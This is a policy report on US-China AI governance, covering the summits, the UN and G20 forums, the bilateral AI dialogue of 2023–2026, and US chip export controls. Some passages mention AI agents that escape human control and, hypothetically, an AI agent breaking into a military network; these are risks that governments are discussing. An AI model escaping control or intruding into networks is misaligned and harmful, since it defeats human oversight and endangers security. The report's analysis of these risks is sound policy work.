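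### The testing network without China

The network of AI safety institutes grew out of the Seoul leaders' annex. The signatories wrote of exchanging information and methods, and possibly building tests together. They described the network as one among "key partners", based on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity", and asked for security precautions around the research. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced plans for a first meeting in San Francisco later in 2024 (Korea Economic Institute, *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*). China has no member in the network, but it has since created a counterpart to the institutes, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls CnAISDA. Its leading figures include Yao and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

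The case for leaving China out of some of this work is strong. A test that measures how well a model plans a cyberattack contains worked examples of cyberattacks, and detailed results show which techniques the strongest models can carry out well. It is also hard to judge whether China is sharing as much in return, because its developers answer to the Communist Party, which can order them to keep silent. These reasons apply much less to incident reports or to common definitions of terms such as "loss of control".

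The ministers in Seoul left some room for this distinction. They wanted their institutes to build partnerships with "other relevant institutions" so that safety work in different countries would be compatible. CnAISDA or a Chinese university could qualify. But either would need an invitation from the network's members, and a reluctant member could easily cite China's failure to sign the ministers' statement as a reason to refuse.

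China proposed something similar in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, launched an initiative at a UN-backed summit in Geneva to pool methods and benchmarks for testing foundation models, and called on organisations worldwide to join. The danger is that the world ends up with two sets of tests, in which case a developer could pass one and fail the other, and each government would trust only its own.

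### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's larger project is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which the Paris signatories had listed as a milestone five months earlier. President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's APEC summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement at the next Shanghai conference, in July 2026. No major Western democracy has joined. The headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

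Chinese officials describe WAICO as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation, which is a different purpose from that of the safety institutes' network. A developing country might join hoping to get cheap models, training or computing, without having a view on loss of control. At the same conference, China's economic planning agency published an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas. One was "security governance", and the others included computing and open ecosystems.

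Xi devoted one of the four parts of his opening speech in Shanghai to safety, Xiao noted, and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi as urging countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and as asking for a governance framework based on consensus. MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, compiled the memo to show that Beijing would be willing to coordinate, so it selected the most encouraging remarks. Even so, Xi spoke about loss of control more directly than the signatories of the Paris and New Delhi texts did. WAICO is still not a safety body, and nothing its founders have announced would let the United States check a Chinese model.

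The United States has groupings of its own. Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. By the end of its second summit, in June 2026, it had 24 signatories, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. At that summit, the United States and 34 other nations signed a joint statement in favour of AI-led growth. Tanner and colleagues mention no safety testing in their description of it. Washington and Beijing are thus each recruiting partners around supplies and growth, and neither group focuses mainly on frontier risk.

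The G7 would be the obvious core of a US-led coalition on frontier safety. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to a working lunch at the G7 summit in Évian in June, where the leaders also discussed sharing information about incidents. Such a coalition could move faster than a body in which China has a say. It would cover the American developers and could agree on common safeguards before they release a model. But it would have no control over Chinese open-weight models, which anyone in its member countries could still download.

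### Does exclusion drive China to build its own bodies?

Many Chinese commentators blame American policy for the split. A writer for China-US Focus, a Hong Kong-based website, says people in China widely see the US-led framework as an exclusive system of rules and alliances that uses talk of security to hide an intent to contain China. If American policy is the cause, admitting China to the testing network might have made WAICO unnecessary.

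The dates mostly count against this. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative predates Bletchley and came seven months before the Seoul leaders planned their network. China participated fully in the Paris summit in February 2025 and signed a statement that the United States rejected, but this inclusion did not slow the project down, and Li proposed WAICO that July. His proposal came five months before Pax Silica existed, although Xiao reports that some in American policy circles regard WAICO as a reply to it. Beijing therefore cannot have got the idea from American alliances, though they may have made it move faster.

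WAICO focuses on access and innovation, where China has models to offer and customers to win. This also fits poorly with the idea that WAICO was a response to exclusion from the summits. If China had mainly resented its absence from the testing network, it would be expected to build a testing network of its own. Among Chinese projects, only the testing initiative launched in Geneva looks like a response to exclusion, though CnAISDA could be another.

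Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, give a reason to think Beijing would have built rival bodies anyway. They argue that countries that set technical standards gain an advantage for their own companies. If governments in Africa or Asia adopt Chinese rules, Chinese developers will already comply, while American ones will face extra costs and political dilemmas. China also earns goodwill by presenting itself as a provider of public goods, though they suspect its engagement is more performance than substance. They list a series of Chinese initiatives, including the one in 2023, a capacity-building plan in 2024 and a governance action plan in 2025. On this account, WAICO continues a policy that China has pursued for years.

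Wong and Fedasiuk also argue that Beijing has so far approached model safety "first and foremost through the lens of regime security". They point to an AI safety benchmark from the same academy that launched the testing initiative in Geneva. Its "content safety" category covers politically sensitive topics, including territorial claims and historical questions. A Western institute would find it hard to endorse a joint safety score that penalized models for describing Taiwan's government accurately.

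That is a good argument against adopting the Chinese benchmark as a whole, but a weaker one against working with China on frontier risk, because testers can separate the subjects. A joint test could be limited to whether a model helps a novice grow a pathogen, a question with the same answer in Beijing and Washington. Wong and Fedasiuk themselves want the United States to take a much more active part in multilateral bodies, so that China does not write the rules alone.

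China's stated reasons concern control and fairness. Cai Cuihong, who works on AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote in May 2026 that China would exchange testing methods and incident reports but would not accept "being folded passively" into rules the United States had defined by itself. Cai also warned against using security as an all-purpose excuse to restrict open-source models and scientific exchange, and said that governance must include the Global South, according to AI Safety in China. Pakistan has similarly warned that safety must not become a pretext for denying technology to others.

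The concern is reasonable, because many poor countries lack chips and expertise, and some of the measures that would keep dangerous models from terrorists would also keep them from those countries. It is also useful to Beijing, because a Chinese diplomat who takes it up gains votes at the UN and builds a case against American export controls. Washington would therefore do more to weaken WAICO's appeal by expanding exchanges with developing countries on models and computing than by offering China more seats, which probably would not stop WAICO.

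Exclusion from technology explains China's conduct better than exclusion from meetings does. Xi's 2023 initiative was partly a complaint about American chip controls, and including China in the testing network would not have resolved that complaint. It might have made a second set of tests unnecessary, which is a smaller gain but the one that matters most for frontier risk.

### Rooms that both can enter

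The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all 193 member states, so neither China nor the US needs an invitation. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from every region, presented its first report at that meeting. Singer traced the panel partly to Bletchley while the UN was still planning it, because it builds on the report that Britain funded. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. It doesn't recommend policies, because its co-chairs think that doing so would politicise the evidence.

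The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to the Dialogue, where she spoke about adoption, growth and liberty. Tanner and colleagues described this as participation "at the working level", and it was a modest delegation for the country with the most at stake. Some participants at a later Brookings discussion thought the Dialogue had given developing countries their first real chance to influence the subject, while others found the talk abstract. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, a month before the Swiss summit.

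Judging by the panel's own figures, the UN is an awkward place to negotiate limits. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, so an agreement between the two would cover about 90% of it. At the UN they would have to bargain in front of 191 other governments, most of which want something else first. But a bilateral deal would look to those governments like the closed club that Cai warned against, and the UN is better placed to win wider acceptance for the deal once it exists. The UN can also maintain a common body of evidence, which is easier when scientists write it and the two governments aren't bargaining over every sentence.

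Britain has proposed another route, through the G20. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that systems might soon improve themselves without human direction. His office said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes China, the United States, India and the EU, so the governments of the main AI developers would all be present, in a much smaller group than the UN.

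The first part of the compact, human control, should be the easiest, because Wu accepted the principle at Bletchley and Xi did so again in Shanghai. Disclosure and independent checks are far more demanding. No text signed by both China and the United States provides for either, and the United States refused even the undemanding Paris statement. If the G20 drops those two parts to secure every member's agreement, the compact, like earlier texts, will only describe the risk. Keeping them would require China and the United States to decide how much each will tell the other about a failure in one of its own laboratories.

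## How direct US-China talks on AI began, stopped and resumed

Governments can agree on how to describe a risk at a summit with dozens of delegations, but they are unlikely to admit a failure or negotiate a limit there. The United States and China have to do that in direct talks. Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, their presidents agreed to start such talks. Officials met once, in Geneva, and then did not formally discuss AI risks again for 28 months.

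| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi, Woodside, California | Agreement to hold government talks on AI risk |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials, Geneva | Separate accounts from each side, no joint statement |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Agreement to hold a government dialogue |
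| 20 September 2026 | Bessent and He Lifeng, New York | First exchange on AI, alongside trade talks |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | Matching texts on a dialogue and an incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | A general line in China's account, and spoken American claims that go further |

### From Woodside to Geneva

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, during the 2023 APEC summit of Pacific economies and agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. Officials met six months later in Geneva. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, describes that meeting as the first formal contact on AI between the two governments.

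The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", and both sides wanted them to continue. But they announced no joint project or new rules. They agreed that AI brings opportunities and serious risks and needs global governance, points both had already endorsed at Bletchley.

### Why Geneva led nowhere

American accounts tend to blame the Chinese delegation. According to them, the United States sent people who understood the technology, while China sent diplomats who wanted the chip controls lifted. The leadership of the two teams partly supports this. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which included senior officials for AI safety and critical technologies. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, although other agencies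 usually handle technical negotiations on AI. The Chinese team did object strongly to the chip controls.

Chinese officials described the meeting differently, as a way of carrying out what the two presidents had agreed near San Francisco. The science ministry, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the industry ministry took part in supporting roles alongside the diplomats. According to Geopolitechs, Beijing treated the talks much like its earlier climate dialogues with Washington, as a technical discussion that also helped to steady the wider relationship. A diplomat who deals with America every day is a sensible choice to lead such talks, and chip controls are a relevant topic because they are Washington's main policy on Chinese AI.

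The Americans also had a complaint. They raised the misuse of AI, including by China, which probably meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses. Neither team could settle the other's complaint. They also disagreed about where rules for AI should come from. China wanted the UN to have a central role and standards to be based on "broad consensus", while the United States did not endorse a central role for the UN and avoided words such as "rules" and "standards".

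The American explanation is roughly right about who attended, but the choice of delegates probably wasn't why the meeting was unproductive. China chose its delegation to suit what it wanted from the talks, and engineers with the same instructions would have made the same protest about chips. Unproductive first meetings between rivals are also quite normal. Geneva looks like a failure mainly because the two governments had agreed to a second round but had not held it by the time Biden left office in January 2025.

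### The nuclear statement and the freeze

Before then, at their last meeting, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself. AI Safety in China credits the Geneva talks with producing the agreement.

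The Geneva talks may have led to the Lima agreement, but the only public evidence is that it came six months later. The US government had promised before either meeting, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xi's agreement was the new development in Lima.

The statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the systems that detect an incoming missile or recommend a response. Under this wording, a president with four minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would still be in control. Neither government gave up much by agreeing, because neither had shown any wish to hand the decision to a computer. The statement is also only loosely connected to frontier AI, since a launch system could run on fairly simple software. It is more useful as a precedent, because two rivals agreed to limit a military use of AI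 without first settling their dispute over chips.

The Trump administration showed little interest in restarting a broader dialogue on AI safety, though many people had expected it to do so. The two governments treated AI mostly as a question of chips and compute. Talks had still not resumed after the summits in Paris and New Delhi, which both countries attended.

### How the talks resumed

Some Chinese experts wanted to end the freeze early. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In February, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference, according to AI Safety in China. They were not stating government policy, but they were unlikely to say such things abroad if Beijing strongly objected. The US, rather than China,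 seems to have changed its position.

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. Four days after he left, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had agreed on a government dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The White House made no formal announcement at first. American aims emerged instead in television interviews, where the two most important speakers did not fully agree.

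Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. He had just described Anthropic's Mythos, which had alarmed governments in April, as a sudden jump in ability. Trump was less certain. When Fox News asked about guardrails, he answered "That could be", and added that they were hard to propose "when we are competing with each other". He also said that America was leading "by a lot", so even a rule that slowed both countries equally could look like a loss to him.

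China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a wider agenda before the summit. He wanted a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". Such an agenda would cover how developers build and test a model, as well as who gets hold of it.

Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to begin. In July, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that they would take place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described them as the first official talks devoted exclusively to AI since Trump's return, with Bessent leading the American side.

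Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September to discuss both trade and AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the economic consultations at some length but, despite its headline, mentioned AI in only one sentence. China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the two sides' "first dialogue" on AI, according to the state broadcaster CCTV, which makes sense only if the Geneva talks belonged to a different series.

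Bessent was more forthcoming. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported his verdict on the meeting. He said the two sides would set up a formal channel with an emergency hotline and try to agree on the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November.

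For the Geneva talks in 2024, Washington sent specialists in AI and critical technologies, and American accounts faulted China for sending generalists. In 2026 economic officials led both teams. Bessent and He meet often and have the authority to strike bargains, which the Geneva delegations lacked. But it is harder to keep AI safety separate from tariffs and chips when the same people negotiate all three in the same weekend.

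### What the two governments wrote in September

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on Friday 25 September. Late that night the White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's cabinet, the State Council, published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI clauses from both versions, which match almost word for word.

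| Point | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | The two countries agreed to establish it | The same |

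Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to American officials, the two sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence. The State Council's English text uses "AI" throughout. The difference in names would be trivial if the White House had not claimed that both sides agreed on one. Because it did, readers have reason to be careful when one government describes what both have agreed, and events in Shenzhen soon added to the need for caution.

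The two texts require very little. A government could keep its promise to "exchange views" by sending someone to a meeting. The incident channel is a more concrete commitment, but in September the two governments had still only agreed to create it. Neither clause defines an incident, names the office that would receive a warning or sets a time limit for giving one. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

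Chinese commentators saw the same gaps. In early October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to CCTV, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The post quotes people close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been very short and that both sides planned to take up specific questions in November. The questions it lists include which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what happens if it fails to.

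The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. This agreement appeared in a one-page Chinese statement that was "light on details", according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, a report for the Associated Press. If an AI agent broke into a military network, officials would presumably have two channels to choose from, and the governments have not explained which one they would use.

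The two presidents were further apart in their remarks than in their texts. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said it must develop under human control. Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Three days after the visit ended, Guo said China was ready to keep talking to Washington, but he put this after the UN's central role in AI governance, according to *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), a report from Xinhua's Japanese service.

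### Shenzhen: what was written and what was only said

Bessent raised expectations for the next meeting in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which would have moved the talks from describing risks to comparing methods.

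Trump and Xi met on 19 November during the APEC summit in Shenzhen, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls again. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". This wording is broader than the Lima statement, but so general that it rules out hardly anything.

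The most specific claim came from Bessent, who spoke to CNBC the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he called the agreement one of the trip's major achievements. But his wording varied. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later in the interview he spoke of not launching a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

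These versions would have very different effects. A rule about any military decision would require human involvement even when a ship's defences have to fire at an incoming missile faster than a sailor can react, or when software schedules fuel deliveries. Neither case would fall under a rule about major operations, and armed forces that already require a commander's order for an attack could comply with that rule without changing anything.

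Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that a week later the two governments had still not explained how the pledge would work. So the two countries' firmest statement on military AI is still the nuclear one from Lima. Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately, but when one side describes a spoken understanding loosely, the other can easily remember it differently.

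It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Bessent was on the trip, so officials could have held a session there that counted as the round. However, Bessent told CNBC what the leaders had agreed and did not mention a separate meeting of officials. On 24 November, five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month, although the magazine may just have been repeating the September text. If officials met, they had not announced a definition of an incident or an exchange of testing methods, both of which they had put off until then. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

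### What each side's experts want from the talks

The published proposals for the dialogue differ less by country than by how much they would ask of each government.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University is among the most cautious. In May, Xiao called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommended narrow subjects on which both sides clearly share risks, according to AI Safety in China. The two governments could compare ways of evaluating models, agree on what their terms mean, and rehearse the same AI emergency, either together or in parallel. Xiao's main worry about accidents is that one country might mistake a malfunction in the other's system for a deliberate attack.

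Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has a longer list, which includes cyberattacks, fraud, the protection of critical infrastructure and AI in nuclear command. Cai's condition is that each side share about as much information as it receives. Cai also warns that the harder each country pursues security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become.

Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague at Tsinghua, would build on the nuclear statement. He wants to bring in the other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and write detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. He thinks a complete ban on AI in the systems that run nuclear forces is unrealistic, so Washington and Beijing would have to agree on red lines for its use there. These would address the biggest gap in the Lima text, which leaves out warning systems and recommendations. Sun's proposal would also require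 each government to discuss some of its most secret equipment, and it would be much harder to verify than Xiao's.

On the American side, Bessent's stated aims are close to Xiao's. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants much more. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes his proposal for safety agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development in exchange for "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposes a "crisis management mechanism" in which the two governments would set red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, model theft and use by third parties.

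The Brookings article rejects both plans as too ambitious for now. It argues that McGuire treats a dialogue about reducing risk as if it were an arms control negotiation, and that Triolo's red lines go beyond what anyone can reasonably expect from the next phase. Scott Singer's 2024 advice to Britain was similarly modest.

Brookings is probably right about McGuire's plan. The wording suggests that China would give up more than the United States, which Cai's principle of reciprocity rules out. The case against Triolo is weaker, because some items on his list are harder than others. Neither government would have to give up much to cooperate on biosecurity, but a red line around cyber operations would restrict both governments' own agencies. Model theft is largely an American complaint about China.

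On the Chinese side, Yuyuan Tantian wants the talks to give more countries a voice, which would suit Beijing's plans for the UN but could slow progress on other issues. It also reports that Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested California could try out forms of cooperation first because the federal government would be slow.

Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar writing in Caixin, thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Two weeks earlier, Bessent had mentioned pre-release testing, so this may be the most practical place to start. The governments could begin by comparing the kinds of tests they expect from their own companies, without having to share any results.

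### Did the summits lead to the talks?

The Bletchley summit ended on 2 November 2023, and on 15 November Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. This timing is the best evidence that the AI summits led to direct talks, but it shows only that one came before the other. Bletchley may have helped by showing both governments that they could endorse the same paragraph about AI with little political risk. But aides usually spend months preparing a meeting between presidents, and Xi had already launched his own AI initiative in October. Worry about AI had also been growing in both countries since ChatGPT appeared a year earlier, and could easily have led to both the summit and the talks.

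The timing of later events mostly counts against the idea that the summits led to direct talks. The Geneva talks took place a week before the Seoul summit, so Seoul cannot have caused them. No official dialogue followed Seoul or Paris. The Beijing agreement came three months after the New Delhi summit, but the New Delhi declaration does not mention frontier risk, so negotiators could have drawn little from it.

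Shared wording is also weak evidence of a link between the summits and the bilateral talks. The phrase "human control" recurs in the bilateral record. Wu Zhaohui used it at Bletchley, but a Chinese government committee had already used it in its 2021 ethical norms for AI. The Bletchley Declaration has only the vaguer "issues of control" and leaves out military AI, the subject of the most specific US-China commitment. Neither government mentioned the summits in its September clauses on AI.

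The influence of the International AI Safety Report is easier to see in the terms experts use, since Xiao and the think tank CICIR both drew on it. But that does not show that either president decided to talk because of it.

The summits and the direct talks involved almost entirely different officials. Wu came from the science ministry, which had only a supporting role in Geneva, and the leading negotiators of 2026 came from finance and trade. The connection is closer among scholars, mainly through Tsinghua. Xiao works there, as do Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who advised on the International AI Safety Report. But Tsinghua's unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution began in October 2019, four years before Bletchley, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). They were still going in August 2026.

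Mythos better explains the timing of the Beijing agreement. It appeared a month earlier, and Bessent, who went on to lead the talks, brought it up just before he announced them. CICIR's essay also cited the model. Later, in September, Xiao pointed to the growing number of incidents involving frontier systems. But Mythos cannot explain why Zhao called for official talks in January, and it seems to have changed minds mainly in Washington.

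The AI talks took their form from the trade negotiations, which gave Trump and Xi a reason to plan four meetings in 2026 and provided the negotiators and the session in New York. Bessent listed AI, trade and investment as the three most important achievements of the Beijing summit. Without the trade truce, an American government alarmed by Mythos might have relied on chip controls and its own defences, and would have had far fewer occasions to raise AI with Xi.

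According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for the September talks because it feared it was losing the AI race, particularly after China gained new AI partners in Shanghai in July. This cannot explain why the dialogue began, because Trump and Xi had agreed to it in May. Competition for partners might have made Washington keener to go ahead, but none of the American officials gave it as a reason.

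The summits therefore probably made a modest contribution to the direct talks. The clearest part was the shared scientific report. Experts from both countries kept drafting and reviewing its text on loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons while the official channel was closed. Negotiators will have some definitions to start from when they discuss what counts as a serious AI incident.

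## How chip export controls affect safety talks

The United States tightened its chip controls two weeks before the Bletchley summit in 2023, and again three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in 2026. China objected both times, but it still sent a vice-minister to Bletchley and hosted the Shenzhen meeting. So the controls have not stopped the two governments from meeting, though they could still limit what each side will tell the other. Some people also hope to use the controls to win safety promises from Beijing.

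### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, lists goods that nobody may send to certain countries without a licence. For AI, the list covers the fastest chips, the servers that contain them, the special memory they need and the machines that make the chips.

BIS uses a score called total processing performance, or TPP, to decide which chips are fast enough to control. The score is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by length makes the speeds comparable. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800, above the main threshold of 4,800. A second test considers the chip's area, because otherwise a buyer could link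 many small, efficient chips that each fall below the threshold.

Chip designers can aim just under any such threshold. The first rule, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with the same computing power but slower connections. BIS dropped the connection test a year later, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400.

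A company selling advanced chips to China has to get a US export licence. *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023) notes that the October 2023 rules, which took effect on 17 November, kept this requirement for the whole of China. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, but the United States also claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology.

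On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply the best chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a licence. Trump officials disputed that there had ever been a gap.

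### Smuggling and renting

Smugglers usually need a company in a third country that buys chips lawfully and passes them on. The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

The US government can put a suspected smuggler on the Entity List, a list of companies that Americans need special permission to supply. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, found that the Commerce Department had added no companies to the list in more than a year. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) quotes former officials who say the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling. Nobody can reliably count smuggled chips, but export controls will stop few of them if officials don't enforce the rules.

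Until November 2026, a Chinese company could also get the computing power legally by renting it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 BIS opinion, repeated in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export because the customer received no chip or software. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy chips that a company in Shanghai could not, and rent that company access to them.

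### Four years of tightening and loosening

American policy has not moved in one direction. The table sets the main decisions beside the nearest developments in the safety talks.

| Date | Chip decision | Effect | Nearest development in the talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips and the tools to make them | Tighter | No AI talks yet |
| 17 October 2023 | New thresholds, without the connection test | Tighter | China attends Bletchley; the presidents agree to talks on 15 November |
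| 2 December 2024 | Controls on advanced memory and more tools | Tighter | No second round before Biden leaves office |
| January 2025 | Biden's worldwide licensing rule, the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter on paper | The same |
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a licence | Tighter | No official talks |
| May 2025 | Trump's Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the worldwide rule | Looser | No official talks |
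| July 2025 | The government agrees to license the H20 | Looser | No official talks |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the H200 | Looser | Agreement on a dialogue in May 2026 |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese-owned companies abroad | Tighter | First exchange in September, later than Bessent had predicted |
| 16 November 2026 | Rule on rented computing | Tighter | The presidents meet three days later |

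The AI Diffusion Rule would have divided the world into tiers and required licences almost everywhere. American companies and allied governments protested, and the rule never came into operation. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the promised replacement was slow to take shape, leaving companies unsure which parts of the old rule still applied.

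The H200 decision was the largest concession. The chip is older than Nvidia's best but has more than six times the H20's score. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, say the decision allowed sales in exchange for a 25% tariff. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

The official reason for the controls is military. BIS described the October 2023 rules as restricting China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". Their stated purpose was not to reduce the risk of an AI accident or a terrorist attack using AI, although a country with less compute may also take longer to build a dangerous model.

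### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS (2026) announced that the new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

To curb smuggling, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires sellers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It chose these countries because it saw a high risk that chips sent there would be diverted to China. Sales to buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the seller must report them.

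The second part covers renting and applies worldwide. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or owned by a parent there. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H200s or roughly 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Data centres that work as a single system count as one. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement also applies if the data centre's owner starts serving Chinese customers only after the chips have arrived.

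Under the threshold, a small developer could still train a model like V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but V3 is two years old and the threshold is far too low for a frontier model. DeepSeek reported that training V3 in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800 chips, which have the same computing power as an H200. With 760 such chips, the same run would take about five months instead of two. Several small, unconnected data centres would be a poor substitute for a large one, because chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly. They would work better for running a finished model, since each centre can answer its own users.

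Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January and can revise the rule afterwards. Both dates fall after 10 January, when the US-China trade truce expires, so Washington could soften the rule as part of a deal to extend the truce. IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump's China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that supporters of a tougher policy feared this.

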